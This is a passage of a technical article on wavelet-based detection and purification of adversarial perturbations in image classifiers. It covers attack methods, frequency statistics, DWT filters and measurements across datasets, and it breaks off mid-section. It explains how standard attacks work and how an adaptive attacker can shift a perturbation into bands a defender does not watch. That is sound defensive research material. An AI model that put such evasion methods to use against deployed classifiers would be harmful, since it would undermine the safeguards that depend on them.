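# Wavelet transforms for detecting and removing adversarial perturbations in images

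## Adversarial perturbations and the case for looking at frequency

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a machine-learning model, chosen to make the model give a wrong output. For an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture to a category such as "panda", the perturbation changes pixel values, often too slightly for a person to notice. One family of defences uses the discrete wavelet transform (DWT), an invertible linear transform that splits an image into a coarse version and detail coefficients at several scales. The idea is that photographs and perturbations have their energy at different scales, so separating them lets a defender detect or remove the perturbation.

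In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images altered in this way. They searched for the smallest change that would move an image to a label of their choice, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried in every network they studied. Random noise was much less effective. On handwritten digits, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, reduced the attacked network's accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but about half of them still got the right label.

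Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, accounted for the difference with a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values. If an attacker adds $\varepsilon$ to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts $\varepsilon$ from every pixel with a negative one, the sum rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. No pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$, but the total grows with the number of pixels, so it can be large for a photograph. Random noise is not aligned with the weights, so its contributions cancel on average. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough near an image for the same reasoning to apply.

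### Norms and attacks

Write $x$ for the clean image, $x'$ for the altered one and $\delta = x' - x$ for the perturbation. The definition in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) makes "small" precise through the norm of this difference, and there is more than one norm to choose from. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the standard formulas, among them:

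$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}\qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

The L2 norm of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, so changes across the whole image add to it. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, however many values change. Turning one black pixel white in a greyscale image, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives 1 in both norms. Shifting all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image by 8/255 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.031 and an L2 norm of about 12. Some researchers state the L-infinity limit $\varepsilon$ on the 0–255 pixel scale instead. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used this scale in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* and kept most of their experiments to $\varepsilon \le 16$ because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all.

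Neither norm depends on how the changes are arranged. Brightening every pixel by $\varepsilon$ and adding a checkerboard of $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ produce perturbations of the same size in both L2 and L-infinity. But the two perturbations look very different, and any tool that separates an image by scale can easily distinguish them.

Researchers test defences against a handful of standard attacks. Some of these fix a budget and do as much damage as possible within it:

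- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, maximises a linear approximation of the classifier's loss (a measure of how wrong its output is) in one step, $x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y))$, where $J$ is the loss and $y$ the correct label.
- The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin and colleagues, maximises the loss by many small steps of the same kind, clipping the image after each step so that it stays within $\varepsilon$ of the original.
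- Projected gradient descent (PGD) is essentially the same procedure, and maximises the loss over any chosen set of allowed perturbations, usually from a random starting point.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) established PGD as a benchmark attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better perturbations.

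Two other attacks turn the problem round and look for the least change that suffices. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced, minimises the L2 size of a perturbation that alters the label: it replaces the classifier with a linear approximation, steps to the nearest decision boundary, and repeats until the label flips. The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) minimises the size of the perturbation plus a weighted penalty for failing to reach the attacker's chosen label. In its L2 form the quantity to minimise is

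$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x+\delta),$$

where $f$ falls to zero once the classifier gives that label. A further setting lets the attacker demand a confident error instead of a marginal one, at the price of a larger change.

How well a detector works depends a good deal on the attack. On GoogLeNet, a classifier for ImageNet photographs, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured average perturbations of 0.19% of the image's L2 norm for DeepFool and 4.7% for FGSM, about 25 times as much. A detector's success against FGSM is therefore weak evidence that it will catch DeepFool.

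### Spatial frequency

*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) describes image frequency as the rate at which pixel values change. In a photograph of someone in a tweed jacket under a clear sky, the sky brightens gradually from top to bottom, which is low frequency. The weave of the jacket alternates between light and dark every few pixels, which is high frequency. The outline of a shoulder against the sky is a single abrupt jump, and building that jump out of smooth waves takes many frequencies, including high ones. Frequency is usually measured in cycles per pixel. The highest possible value along a row or column is 0.5, where pixels alternate between light and dark. The checkerboard perturbation has this frequency in both directions, and the uniform brightening has frequency zero.

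The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of such waves, so we can measure how much of each frequency the image contains. Natural scenes contain much more of the low frequencies than the high ones. *A toolbox for calculating quantitative image properties in aesthetics research* illustrates this with photographs filtered into coarse and fine components, and its examples show amplitude falling as a power law as frequency rises. Power is the square of amplitude, and *Natural image statistics for mouse vision* gives its average form as $1/f^{\alpha}$, where $f$ is frequency and $\alpha$ is about 2. Doubling the frequency therefore cuts the power to about a quarter. Between 1/64 and 1/2 of a cycle per pixel, a factor of 32 in frequency, power drops about a thousandfold.

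The law describes power at each frequency, and there are more distinct frequencies at the fine end than at the coarse end. The fine detail of a photograph can therefore hold a fair amount of energy when summed over a whole band, even though power falls steeply when one compares single coefficients. The exponent is also only an average, and it varied widely around 2 from image to image in earlier measurements that *Temporal Statistics of Natural Image Sequences* cites. Some kinds of picture depart from the pattern altogether, and *Visual adaptation and the amplitude spectra of radiological images* describes the spectra of certain medical images as highly unnatural.

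Gaussian noise has the same power at every frequency, as Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. They call it high-frequency only relative to natural images, whose power falls as frequency rises. If the noise and an image with $\alpha = 2$ have equal power at some frequency, the noise has four times the image's power at twice that frequency and sixteen times at four times it. The noise is therefore easier to detect at the high frequencies of fine detail than at the low frequencies of a sky's slow gradient. Yin and colleagues describe as common the hypothesis that adversarial perturbations also lie mainly at high frequencies. If so, a defender should look for them at the frequencies where the photograph has little power.

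### Removing a perturbation and detecting one

A defender can use such a band for purification or detection. Purification means altering an input before classification so that a perturbation loses its effect. *Fragile by Design* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple filters that smooth fine noise while preserving edges to generative models that reconstruct a clean-looking image. None of them requires retraining the classifier. Detection means deciding whether an input carries a perturbation, so that the system can reject it. As Xiong and colleagues note, identifying an adversarial example does not guarantee classifying it correctly. When a detector rejects an input, the user gets no classification, while a purifier always outputs an image, even if the perturbation still has its effect.

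How well a defence performs depends on what the attacker knows about it. An oblivious attacker does not take the defence into account, while an adaptive attacker knows the defence and plans for it. An attacker can have every weight of the classifier and still be oblivious to a filter in front of it. *FlowPure* (2025) reports results against both kinds of attacker for a purifier built on a generative model. The deterministic variant gave the best results against oblivious attackers, while a second variant, with added randomness, outperformed earlier purifiers against fully adaptive ones. A ranking of defences against one kind of attacker may not hold against the other.

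Most detectors compute a score for each input and flag those above a threshold. The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. When attacks are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones even at a modest false positive rate. For example, if 100 of 10,000 inputs are adversarial, a detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

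Researchers compare detectors without fixing a threshold by plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate for all thresholds and taking the area under the curve (AUC). A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly drawn adversarial input scores higher than a randomly drawn clean one (counting ties as half), so it depends on which clean inputs are used. An experiment on deepfake detectors in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) used a median filter, not wavelets, and gives an extreme example. The same score had an AUC of 0.872 against clean images and 0.225 against JPEG-compressed ones, which means a harmless compressed image outscored an attacked one more than three-quarters of the time.

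### Four premises

Because the DWT is linear, the coefficients of an altered image are the coefficients of the clean image plus those of the perturbation. If $X_b$ and $D_b$ stand for the two sets of coefficients in a band $b$, the energy of the altered image in that band (the sum of its squared coefficients) is

$$\|X_b + D_b\|^2 = \|X_b\|^2 + \|D_b\|^2 + 2\,X_b\cdot D_b .$$

The last term is near zero when the perturbation is unrelated to the image's detail, which leaves the image's energy plus the perturbation's. The case for wavelet defences rests on four claims about these two energies and about attackers, who control the perturbation.

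1. **Perturbations stand out in bands where clean images have little energy.** In symbols, $\|D_b\|^2$ is large compared with a typical $\|X_b\|^2$ for some band $b$. If this is false, the perturbation is mixed in with the photograph at every scale. A purifier then has no band it can clean without cutting into the picture as well, and a detector has no band in which to look.

2. **The classifier can do without what the defender removes from those bands.** Fine detail that is faint to a person may still help a network tell one breed of dog from another. If the premise is false, purification lowers accuracy on clean images, and even an attacked image that has lost its perturbation may get the wrong label. The first premise gives no protection here: in *Trans-defense* (2025), the developers of a learned denoiser saw perturbations mostly in the detail bands but warned that deleting those bands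 would cost clean accuracy. A detector that only measures coefficients can ignore this premise, since the classifier still receives the original image. A detector that compares the classifier's predictions before and after filtering cannot, because a clean image whose label changes under the filter looks like an attack.

3. **Clean images differ from one another in those bands by less than a perturbation adds.** This concerns the spread of $\|X_b\|^2$ across images, where the first premise concerned its typical size. Suppose clean images average 100 units of energy in a band and a perturbation adds 20. If the standard deviation among clean images is 5, the addition is four standard deviations and easy to see. If it is 60, the addition vanishes among the differences between a tweed jacket and a clear sky. A detector has only the image in front of it, without the clean original for comparison.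 When the premise fails, the scores of clean and attacked images overlap, and the defender must accept either many false positives or many missed attacks, even though the *average* attacked image plainly has more energy in the band.

4. **The attacker does not move the perturbation to other bands.** The other premises describe perturbations that existing attacks happen to produce. An adaptive attacker can add a constraint to the optimisation and search only among perturbations that avoid the bands the defender watches or cleans. If such perturbations exist and stay small, a purifier removes the wrong coefficients and a detector measures the wrong ones, however good their results against oblivious attackers. The failure may also be partial. Where avoiding those bands forces the attacker to make a larger change elsewhere, the defence raises the cost of an attack without preventing it.

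## How the discrete wavelet transform splits an image by scale

All four premises concern bands, which a defender sets by choosing a wavelet and a number of levels. The standard way to compute the transform comes from Mallat's 1989 paper *A Theory for Multiresolution Signal Decomposition*, which showed that it can be done by applying two short filters repeatedly.

### From a row of pixels to four sub-bands

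A filter in this sense is a short list of weights that slides along a row of pixels and gives a weighted sum at each position. The DWT needs a low-pass filter $h$, which averages neighbouring pixels and so preserves slow changes, and a high-pass filter $g$, which takes differences between neighbours and so preserves fast ones. The algorithm then downsamples: it keeps every other output of each filter and discards the rest. For a row $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$ the two results are

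$$s_k=\sum_l h_l\,x_{2k+l}\qquad\qquad d_k=\sum_l g_l\,x_{2k+l}.$$

The simplest filter pair is the Haar wavelet, with $h=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $g=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. It takes the pixels two at a time and computes their sum and difference, both divided by $\sqrt2$. Calder, in *The Discrete Wavelet Transform*, uses the row (7, 5, 6, 3, 2, 5, 4, 1) as an example. The scaled sums form the low-pass half, (8.49, 6.36, 4.95, 3.54), a shorter row with the same downward trend. The scaled differences form the high-pass half, (1.41, 2.12, −2.12, 2.12).

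Discarding half of each output loses nothing. Eight pixels go in and eight coefficients come out, and the sum and difference of a pair determine both of its members: (8.49 + 1.41)/√2 gives back the 7 and (8.49 − 1.41)/√2 the 5. Longer filters overlap from one pair to the next, so their weights have to satisfy conditions for this to work. Walden, in *Wavelet Analysis of Discrete Time Series*, gives them for a low-pass filter of even length $L$:

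$$\sum_l h_l^2=1,\qquad \sum_l h_l\,h_{l+2n}=0\ \text{ for every integer } n\neq 0,\qquad g_l=(-1)^l\,h_{L-1-l}.$$

The low-pass filter has unit energy and is orthogonal to copies of itself shifted by an even number of pixels. The high-pass filter is the low-pass filter in reverse order, with the sign of every second coefficient flipped. If the filters also have suitable frequency behaviour, the whole transform is orthonormal, meaning that it rotates the image's vector of pixel values, possibly with a reflection.

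For an image, the algorithm first filters and downsamples every row, which leaves two images of half the width. It then does the same to every column of both. The outcome is four images of a quarter of the original size. In the convention used here, the first letter of a sub-band's name stands for the filter along the rows and the second for the filter along the columns:

- LL is low-pass in both directions, a coarse copy of the image.
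- HL is high-pass along the rows, so it responds to changes from left to right, such as the side of a door frame.
- LH is high-pass along the columns and responds to changes from top to bottom, such as a horizon.
- HH is high-pass in both directions and responds to corners and checkerboards.

Mallat illustrated the division with an image of a white square on a black background. The horizontal edges, vertical edges and corners each produced large coefficients in a different detail image.

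Papers can be hard to compare because some researchers swap the names LH and HL, and "horizontal detail" has two opposite meanings. In Calder's lecture, it is the difference between the upper and lower rows, which is large at a horizontal edge. The teaching demonstration *Image & Video Compression · Wavelets* uses "horizontal" for the result of differencing along the rows. A claim that perturbations favour one of the two bands is therefore ambiguous until the reader checks the formulas.

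The steps above make up one level of the transform. For level 2, the algorithm applies the same steps only to LL, and for level 3 it applies them to the new LL. After $J$ levels there are $3J+1$ sub-bands. A greyscale image of 224 × 224 pixels gives three detail bands of 112 × 112 coefficients at level 1, three of 56 × 56 at level 2, three of 28 × 28 at level 3, and a final LL of 28 × 28. The total is 50,176 coefficients, the same as the number of pixels. For a colour image, one can transform each channel separately.

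Because each round starts from an image half as wide as the last, the same short filter covers twice as many of the original pixels in each direction. A Haar coefficient depends on a block of 2 × 2 pixels at level 1, 4 × 4 at level 2 and 8 × 8 at level 3. The frequencies halve at each level. Walden gives the nominal frequency range of the level-$j$ detail coefficients along a single row as $1/2^{j+1}$ to $1/2^j$ cycles per pixel, which is 1/4 to 1/2 at level 1 and 1/8 to 1/4 at level 2.

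The frequency ranges are only nominal, because no short filter cuts off sharply. The Haar high-pass filter captures a fraction $\sin^2(\pi f)$ of the energy of a wave with a frequency of $f$ cycles per pixel. At $f = 1/8$, well below the range of level 1, it still captures 15%.

### Two perturbations of one block

Applying the Haar filters to the rows and then the columns of a 2 × 2 block with $a, b$ in the upper row and $c, d$ in the lower one gives

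$$\mathrm{LL}=\frac{a+b+c+d}{2},\qquad \mathrm{HL}=\frac{a-b+c-d}{2},$$

$$\mathrm{LH}=\frac{a+b-c-d}{2},\qquad \mathrm{HH}=\frac{a-b-c+d}{2}.$$

HL is the horizontal difference and LH is the vertical difference. LL is twice the average brightness of the block, so it can exceed the largest pixel value. With the factor 1/2, the inverse has the same form as the transform, for example $a = (\mathrm{LL}+\mathrm{HL}+\mathrm{LH}+\mathrm{HH})/2$. Calder leaves out this factor and divides by 4 when inverting. He also reverses the signs of HL and LH, which doesn't change the energy in any band.

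Take a patch of sky with the values 100 and 102 above 101 and 103. The sum is 406, so LL is 203. The horizontal difference is −2, because the patch gets lighter to the right, and the vertical difference is −1, because it gets slightly lighter towards the bottom. HH is 0. Now add one of three perturbations:

| Added to the block | New pixels (upper row; lower row) | L-infinity norm | L2 norm | LL | HL | LH | HH |
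|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100, 102; 101, 103 | 0 | 0 | 203 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Checkerboard of +4 and −4 | 104, 98; 97, 107 | 4 | 8 | 203 | −2 | −1 | 8 |
| Constant +4 | 104, 106; 105, 107 | 4 | 8 | 211 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| +8 on the first pixel only | 108, 102; 101, 103 | 8 | 8 | 207 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The checkerboard perturbation changes only HH, from 0 to 8. The constant perturbation is the same size in both norms but changes only LL, from 203 to 211. A defender who knows that smooth sky has an HH near zero can see that the first block is abnormal. Setting HH back to zero and inverting the transform restores the pixels to exactly 100, 102, 101 and 103. This method doesn't work against the constant perturbation, because an LL of 211 is normal for a slightly brighter patch of sky.

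The recovery is exact only because the clean HH happened to be zero. In a block from the tweed jacket, the same step would erase some of the weave along with the checkerboard.

### Linearity and conservation of energy

The example relies on two properties. The first is linearity, on which the four premises already relied. With $W$ for the whole transform,

$$W(x+\delta)=Wx+W\delta .$$

Because the transform is linear, the checkerboard adds (0, 0, 0, 8) to the four coefficients of any block, whether it shows sky or tweed. Researchers can therefore study a perturbation on its own by subtracting the clean image from the attacked one and transforming the difference. The processing stops being linear once a purifier treats coefficients differently according to their size, as thresholding does.

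The second property holds for orthonormal wavelets. The total of the squared coefficients equals the total of the squared pixel values, so for a perturbation with coefficients $D_b$ in band $b$,

$$\|\delta\|_2^2=\sum_b\|D_b\|^2 .$$

In every perturbed row of the table, the squares of the coefficient changes sum to 64, whether one coefficient changes by 8 or four change by 4 each. An attacker with an L2 limit therefore has a fixed amount of energy to distribute across the bands. Putting less energy in one band leaves more for the others, but the total always equals the energy of the pixel changes. By the same identity, deleting a band during purification changes the image by an L2 distance equal to the square root of that band's energy.

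The energy of the *attacked* image also includes the cross term between image and perturbation. The checkerboard raises the energy of HH from 0 to 64, with no cross term because the clean coefficient is zero. The constant raises the energy of LL from 41,209 to 44,521. Of this 3,312 increase, 64 is the perturbation's own energy and 3,248 is the cross term, $2\times203\times8$. A small perturbation can therefore raise a band's energy by a large amount.

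No such identity holds for the L-infinity norm. A Haar coefficient at level $j$ is a sum of $4^j$ pixels, each with weight $+1/2^j$ or $-1/2^j$. If no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the coefficient can change by at most $2^j\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 4$, this limit is 8 at level 1, as in the checkerboard example, and 32 at level 3. To reach 32, an attacker must change all 64 pixels in a block by the full 4, choosing the sign of each change to fit that coefficient's weights.

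### A perturbation with equal energy at every frequency

The last row of the table shows a change to a single pixel, which has the same power at every frequency. Each of the four sub-bands at level 1 received a quarter of the change's energy, so the three detail bands together held 75%. Level 2 divides the quarter in LL the same way, with 18.75% of the total going to its detail bands and 6.25% to the new LL. Level 3 leaves 4.69% in its detail bands and 1.56% in the last LL.

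Gaussian noise gives the same percentages on average. As Walden notes, an orthonormal transform turns independent Gaussian noise into independent Gaussian noise with the same variance, so the expected energy of a coefficient is the same in every band. The energy in a band is then simply proportional to the number of coefficients in it:

| Sub-bands of a 224 × 224 image | Coefficients | Share of the energy |
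|---|---|---|
| Level 1: HL, LH, HH | 37,632 | 75% |
| Level 2: HL, LH, HH | 9,408 | 18.75% |
| Level 3: HL, LH, HH | 2,352 | 4.69% |
| Last LL | 784 | 1.56% |

These percentages are the baseline for any measurement of real perturbations. Noise spread evenly across all frequencies puts 75% of its energy in the finest detail bands, so a perturbation is weighted toward fine detail only if its share there is higher than that.

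In a photograph whose power falls as $1/f^2$, the average squared coefficient drops to a quarter from one level to the next finer one, while the number of coefficients rises fourfold, so the detail bands of each level have about the same total energy. Mallat derived a constant energy ratio between levels for fractal noise, an idealised texture whose spectrum follows a power law exactly, and used it to recover the fractal dimension of a cloud-like test image to within 3%. Relative to a photograph with a $1/f^2$ spectrum, the flat perturbation has four times as much energy at level 1 as at level 2, and sixteen times as much as at level 3. This is the quantitative basis for the first premise, but it assumes that the perturbation is flat and that the image has an exponent of 2.

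A total also hides how unevenly a photograph's detail is distributed within a band. Mallat found that the histograms of detail coefficients were symmetrical peaks centred on zero, at all resolutions and orientations. He described them with the formula

$$p(u)\propto e^{-(|u|/\alpha)^{\beta}},$$

where $u$ is the value of a coefficient, $\alpha$ sets the width of the peak and $\beta$ its shape. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the exponent of the power spectrum.) A Gaussian has $\beta = 2$, and Mallat's typical example had $\beta = 1.14$, which means more values very near zero and more very large ones. The large ones lie around edges and in textured areas. He fitted the formula to only seven images and intended it as a qualitative model, but the pattern is useful to a defender: across much of a photograph the fine coefficients are close to zero, and a small perturbation has little to hide behind.

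### Location, and what the Fourier transform and the DCT do with it

The Fourier transform would separate the checkerboard from the constant just as well, but its individual coefficients do not show where in the image a detail lies. Each Fourier wave extends over the entire image, so a high-frequency coefficient combines the weave of the jacket with anything an attacker has added to the sky. In a wavelet sub-band, the coefficients for the jacket and the sky are in different places, so the defender can look for fine detail where there should be none.

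Changing one pixel of a 224 × 224 image changes all 50,176 Fourier coefficients by the same magnitude, but it changes only ten coefficients in a three-level Haar transform, one in each sub-band. Calder explains the Fourier result with an uncertainty principle: for a signal of $n$ values, the number of non-zero values multiplied by the number of non-zero Fourier coefficients is at least $n$. A change to one pixel must therefore spread over all the frequencies, and a pure wave must spread over all the pixels. Wavelets are a compromise, which Mallat describes as lying between the spatial and Fourier domains.

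JPEG compression uses another compromise, the discrete cosine transform (DCT) on blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. The DCT rewrites each block as a sum of 64 cosine patterns, so changing one pixel changes all 64 coefficients of its block and none elsewhere. The location is therefore accurate to within eight pixels at every frequency. A block is large compared with a single-pixel speck but much too small for a shadow 50 pixels wide, which appears only as a difference between the averages of neighbouring blocks. The DWT adapts the size of the region to the frequency, using 2 × 2 pixels for the finest Haar coefficients and larger squares for coarser ones.

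The block DCT separates high frequencies much more finely than the DWT. Its patterns have frequencies spaced 1/16 of a cycle per pixel apart in each direction, while level 1 of the DWT groups all frequencies from 1/4 to 1/2. If a perturbation occupied a narrow range of frequencies near 0.4, the DCT would isolate it better.

### Wavelet packets

A wavelet packet decomposition also gives that finer division, by splitting the detail bands again in the same way as LL. Walden explains that $j$ levels divide the frequencies along a row into $2^j$ bands of equal width. Three levels therefore give eight bands, each 1/16 of a cycle per pixel wide, the same spacing as in the 8 × 8 DCT. In two dimensions, three levels give 64 sub-bands, compared with ten in the ordinary DWT. A perturbation with a flat spectrum puts 1.56% of its energy in each of the 64.

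Separating frequencies more finely makes their location less precise, because every coefficient at the third level, including those for the finest detail, now depends on at least 8 × 8 pixels. Downsampling a high-pass band also reverses the order of its frequencies. For example, if a checkerboard of +4 and −4 covers the whole image, HH is 8 in every block. Because these values don't vary, the next split sends them all to the *low-pass* part of HH. Walden's algorithm restores the order by swapping the two filters in the affected branches. Without that step, a detector would look for the highest frequencies in the wrong sub-band.

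### Longer filters

The sky block had horizontal and vertical differences of −2 and −1, although it contained nothing except a gentle slope. Longer filters can ignore such slopes. The Daubechies family, named after the mathematician Ingrid Daubechies, uses $2A$ weights to obtain $A$ vanishing moments. This means that the high-pass filter gives zero for any stretch of pixels that follows a polynomial of degree less than $A$. Haar is the first member, with $A=1$, and gives zero only where the brightness is constant. The second, usually called db2, has the high-pass weights

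$$(-0.129,\ -0.224,\ 0.837,\ -0.483).$$

For the row 100, 102, 104, 106, db2 gives detail coefficients of zero, while Haar gives −1.41 for each pair. Smooth regions of a clean image therefore leave less in the detail bands with db2, which makes a perturbation there easier to see. Db2 also separates frequencies more cleanly. It lets about 6% of the energy of a wave at 1/8 of a cycle per pixel into level 1, compared with 15% for Haar.

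Longer filters locate features less precisely, and the loss of precision grows with each level. By Walden's formula, a filter of $L$ weights spans $(2^j-1)(L-1)+1$ pixels at level $j$. At level 3 this is 8 pixels for Haar and 50 for a filter of eight weights. With the longer filter, an edge affects many more coefficients, and more coefficients depend on pixels beyond the image border, which the algorithm has to supply. Mallat reflects the image at its border, and Walden wraps the end of a series round to its beginning.

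Daubechies filters are also asymmetric, which shifts a coefficient away from the feature that produced it. Symlets, which Walden calls "least-asymmetric" filters, have the same length and number of vanishing moments but are nearly symmetric, so a fixed shift lines the coefficients up with the image. Haar is the only orthonormal wavelet with short, real filters that is exactly symmetric, so any other symmetric wavelet must give up at least one of those properties. Starck and Fadili (2007), in *Numerical Issues When Using Wavelets*, call the 9/7 filters of the JPEG 2000 image format the most used of all. These filters are symmetric but biorthogonal, meaning that one pair takes the image apart and a different pair rebuilds it. Reconstruction is still exact and the transform is still linear, but the energies of the bands no longer add up exactly to the energy of the image.

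### Sensitivity to small shifts

Because of downsampling, shifting an image by one pixel can change its detail coefficients, which can mislead a detector. For example, in a row with a sharp edge, 10, 10, 20, 20, Haar pairs the two tens and the two twenties. Both differences are zero, so the edge is absent from the level-1 detail. If the image shifts one pixel to the right, the row becomes 10, 10, 10, 20. The second pair now straddles the edge, and its difference is −7.07, with an energy of 50. Part of the energy has moved from the coarser bands into the level-1 detail, although the scene is the same.

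A clean photograph cropped one pixel differently can therefore get a different detection score, which adds to the spread of scores among clean images that the third premise requires to be small. Purifiers have a related problem, because altering wavelet coefficients and rebuilding the image from them produces many artefacts, which Starck and Fadili attribute to the loss of shift invariance.

The remedy is to skip the downsampling, as Nason and Silverman do in *The Stationary Wavelet Transform and some Statistical Applications*. Other researchers call essentially the same transform the undecimated or maximal overlap transform. To reach coarser scales without shrinking the image, the algorithm stretches the filters by inserting zeros between neighboring weights, one at level 2 and three at level 3. Every sub-band keeps the full size of the image, and when the image shifts by a pixel, the coefficients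 shift with it, except near the borders.

Walden also divides each filter by $\sqrt2$ in every direction it acts, to compensate for the extra coefficients. The edge then contributes a single difference of (10 − 20)/2 = −5. Its energy is 25 wherever the edge falls, which is the average of the 0 and 50 that the ordinary transform gives for the two positions.

With this scaling, the energies of the bands still add up to the energy of the image, but the transform is no longer orthonormal. Three levels produce ten full-size sub-bands, so a 224 × 224 image has about half a million coefficients instead of 50,176. Neighbouring coefficients share pixels, so they are correlated even when the perturbation is pure noise, and a statistical test that treats them as independent will overstate the evidence.

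## At which scales adversarial perturbations lie

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial perturbations are a high-frequency phenomenon, partly because they have measured different things. With $D_b$ and $X_b$ again standing for the coefficients of the perturbation and of the clean image in band $b$, three quantities are easy to confuse:

- The *energy share*, $\|D_b\|^2/\|\delta\|^2$, is the fraction of the perturbation's energy that lies in the band.
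- The *relative energy*, $\|D_b\|^2/\|X_b\|^2$, compares the perturbation with the image in the same band.
- The *effect* is how far the perturbation's coefficients in that band change the classifier's output. It has no simple formula, because it depends on the network.

Suppose an image has 10,000 units of energy in LL and 50 in its detail bands, and a perturbation adds 60 units to LL and 40 to the detail bands. Most of the perturbation is then in LL, but its energy relative to the image's is 0.006 there and 0.8 in the detail bands, so a detector should look at the detail bands. If the 60 units in LL cause the wrong label, however, a purifier that deletes the detail bands will remove the part of the perturbation that is easier to detect without correcting the label.

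The first premise concerns relative energy, which is enough for detection. For purification to work, the parts of the perturbation that mislead the classifier must also lie in the bands that the purifier cleans.

### A flat spectrum against a falling one

Yin and colleagues attacked every image in a test set with PGD, subtracted the clean images from the attacked ones, and averaged the Fourier magnitudes of the differences over the successful attacks. For a normally trained network, the perturbations were spread uniformly across frequencies. They therefore had about 75% of their energy in the finest detail bands, as Gaussian noise does, and were high-frequency only relative to photographs.

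Both sides of the dispute can cite this result. Most of the perturbation's energy is in fine detail, and its relative energy is also highest there, but the attack did not favor any frequency.

Yin and colleagues also warned that the statistics of adversarial perturbations are not well defined, since they depend on how the attacker constructs the perturbation. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), for example, alters the compressed representation inside an image-generating model, and the model's decoder turns these alterations into smooth, structured changes to the picture. The energy of the resulting perturbations is concentrated near frequency zero and falls off steeply, while attacks that follow gradients pixel by pixel, such as FGSM and PGD, keep more energy at high frequencies. Nearly all the measurements below concern pixel-gradient attacks, so they are evidence about only one way of making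 perturbations.

### Dependence on the dataset

Many of the early experiments used CIFAR-10, which contains 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, compared it with ImageNet and with Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version with 64 × 64 images. They trained ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on each dataset and attacked it with PGD. They computed the gradient of the network's highest output with respect to the perturbation, applied the DCT to this gradient, and averaged over the validation images. The gradient was strongest at high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and at low to middle frequencies on Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet.

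This gradient describes how strongly the output responds to each frequency, so it is closer to a measure of a perturbation's effect at each frequency than of its share of energy there. Maiya and colleagues argue from the chain rule that the gradient is also proportional to the perturbation's spectrum. That is doubtful for an L-infinity attack, which keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. Taking the sign of a sine wave produces a square wave, which has 19% of its energy at three or more times the original frequency. Maiya and colleagues also note that taking the sign moves some low-frequency information into high frequencies. A perturbation for an ImageNet classifier may therefore contain plenty of fine detail even if the network responds mainly to coarse changes.

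Another of their experiments suggests why the datasets differ. They trained networks on images with frequencies randomly deleted from one quarter of the DCT spectrum, then tested the networks on normal images. Deleting 90% of the lowest quarter reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Heavy deletion in the highest quarter made little or no difference, except on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet classifier evidently learned more from low frequencies, and it was also vulnerable to perturbations there.

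Image size does not seem to explain all of this, although a feature 4 pixels wide in a CIFAR-10 image would be 28 pixels wide in a 224 × 224 version of the same picture. Maiya and colleagues report similar behaviour at different image sizes. In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. For each dataset they computed PGD perturbations against ResNet-18, kept only the lowest or only the highest frequencies of each perturbation, and added the filtered perturbation to the clean image. At equal bandwidths, the high-frequency part did more damage on CIFAR-10, and the low-frequency part did more on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Size cannot account for the difference between the two CIFAR datasets, because their images are the same size, though those in CIFAR-100 belong to 100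 classes.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) finds a similar contrast between datasets in perturbations for a vision transformer, a newer architecture that divides the image into patches and relates every patch to every other. With ordinary training on ImageNet, the transformer relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart did, and more on middle frequencies than the two other ImageNet models in the comparison. Each spectrum was scaled to a maximum of 1, so the comparison concerns the shape of the spectra and not the amount of energy.

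### Dependence on the network

The dataset only partly explains the scales at which perturbations lie, because attacks on two networks trained on the same images can produce different perturbations. Huang and colleagues trained a second ResNet-18 on each dataset using only blurred images. For CIFAR-10 they kept frequencies up to 1/4 of a cycle per pixel in each direction, nominally the range LL contains after one level of the DWT, so this network learned to classify without the finest detail bands.

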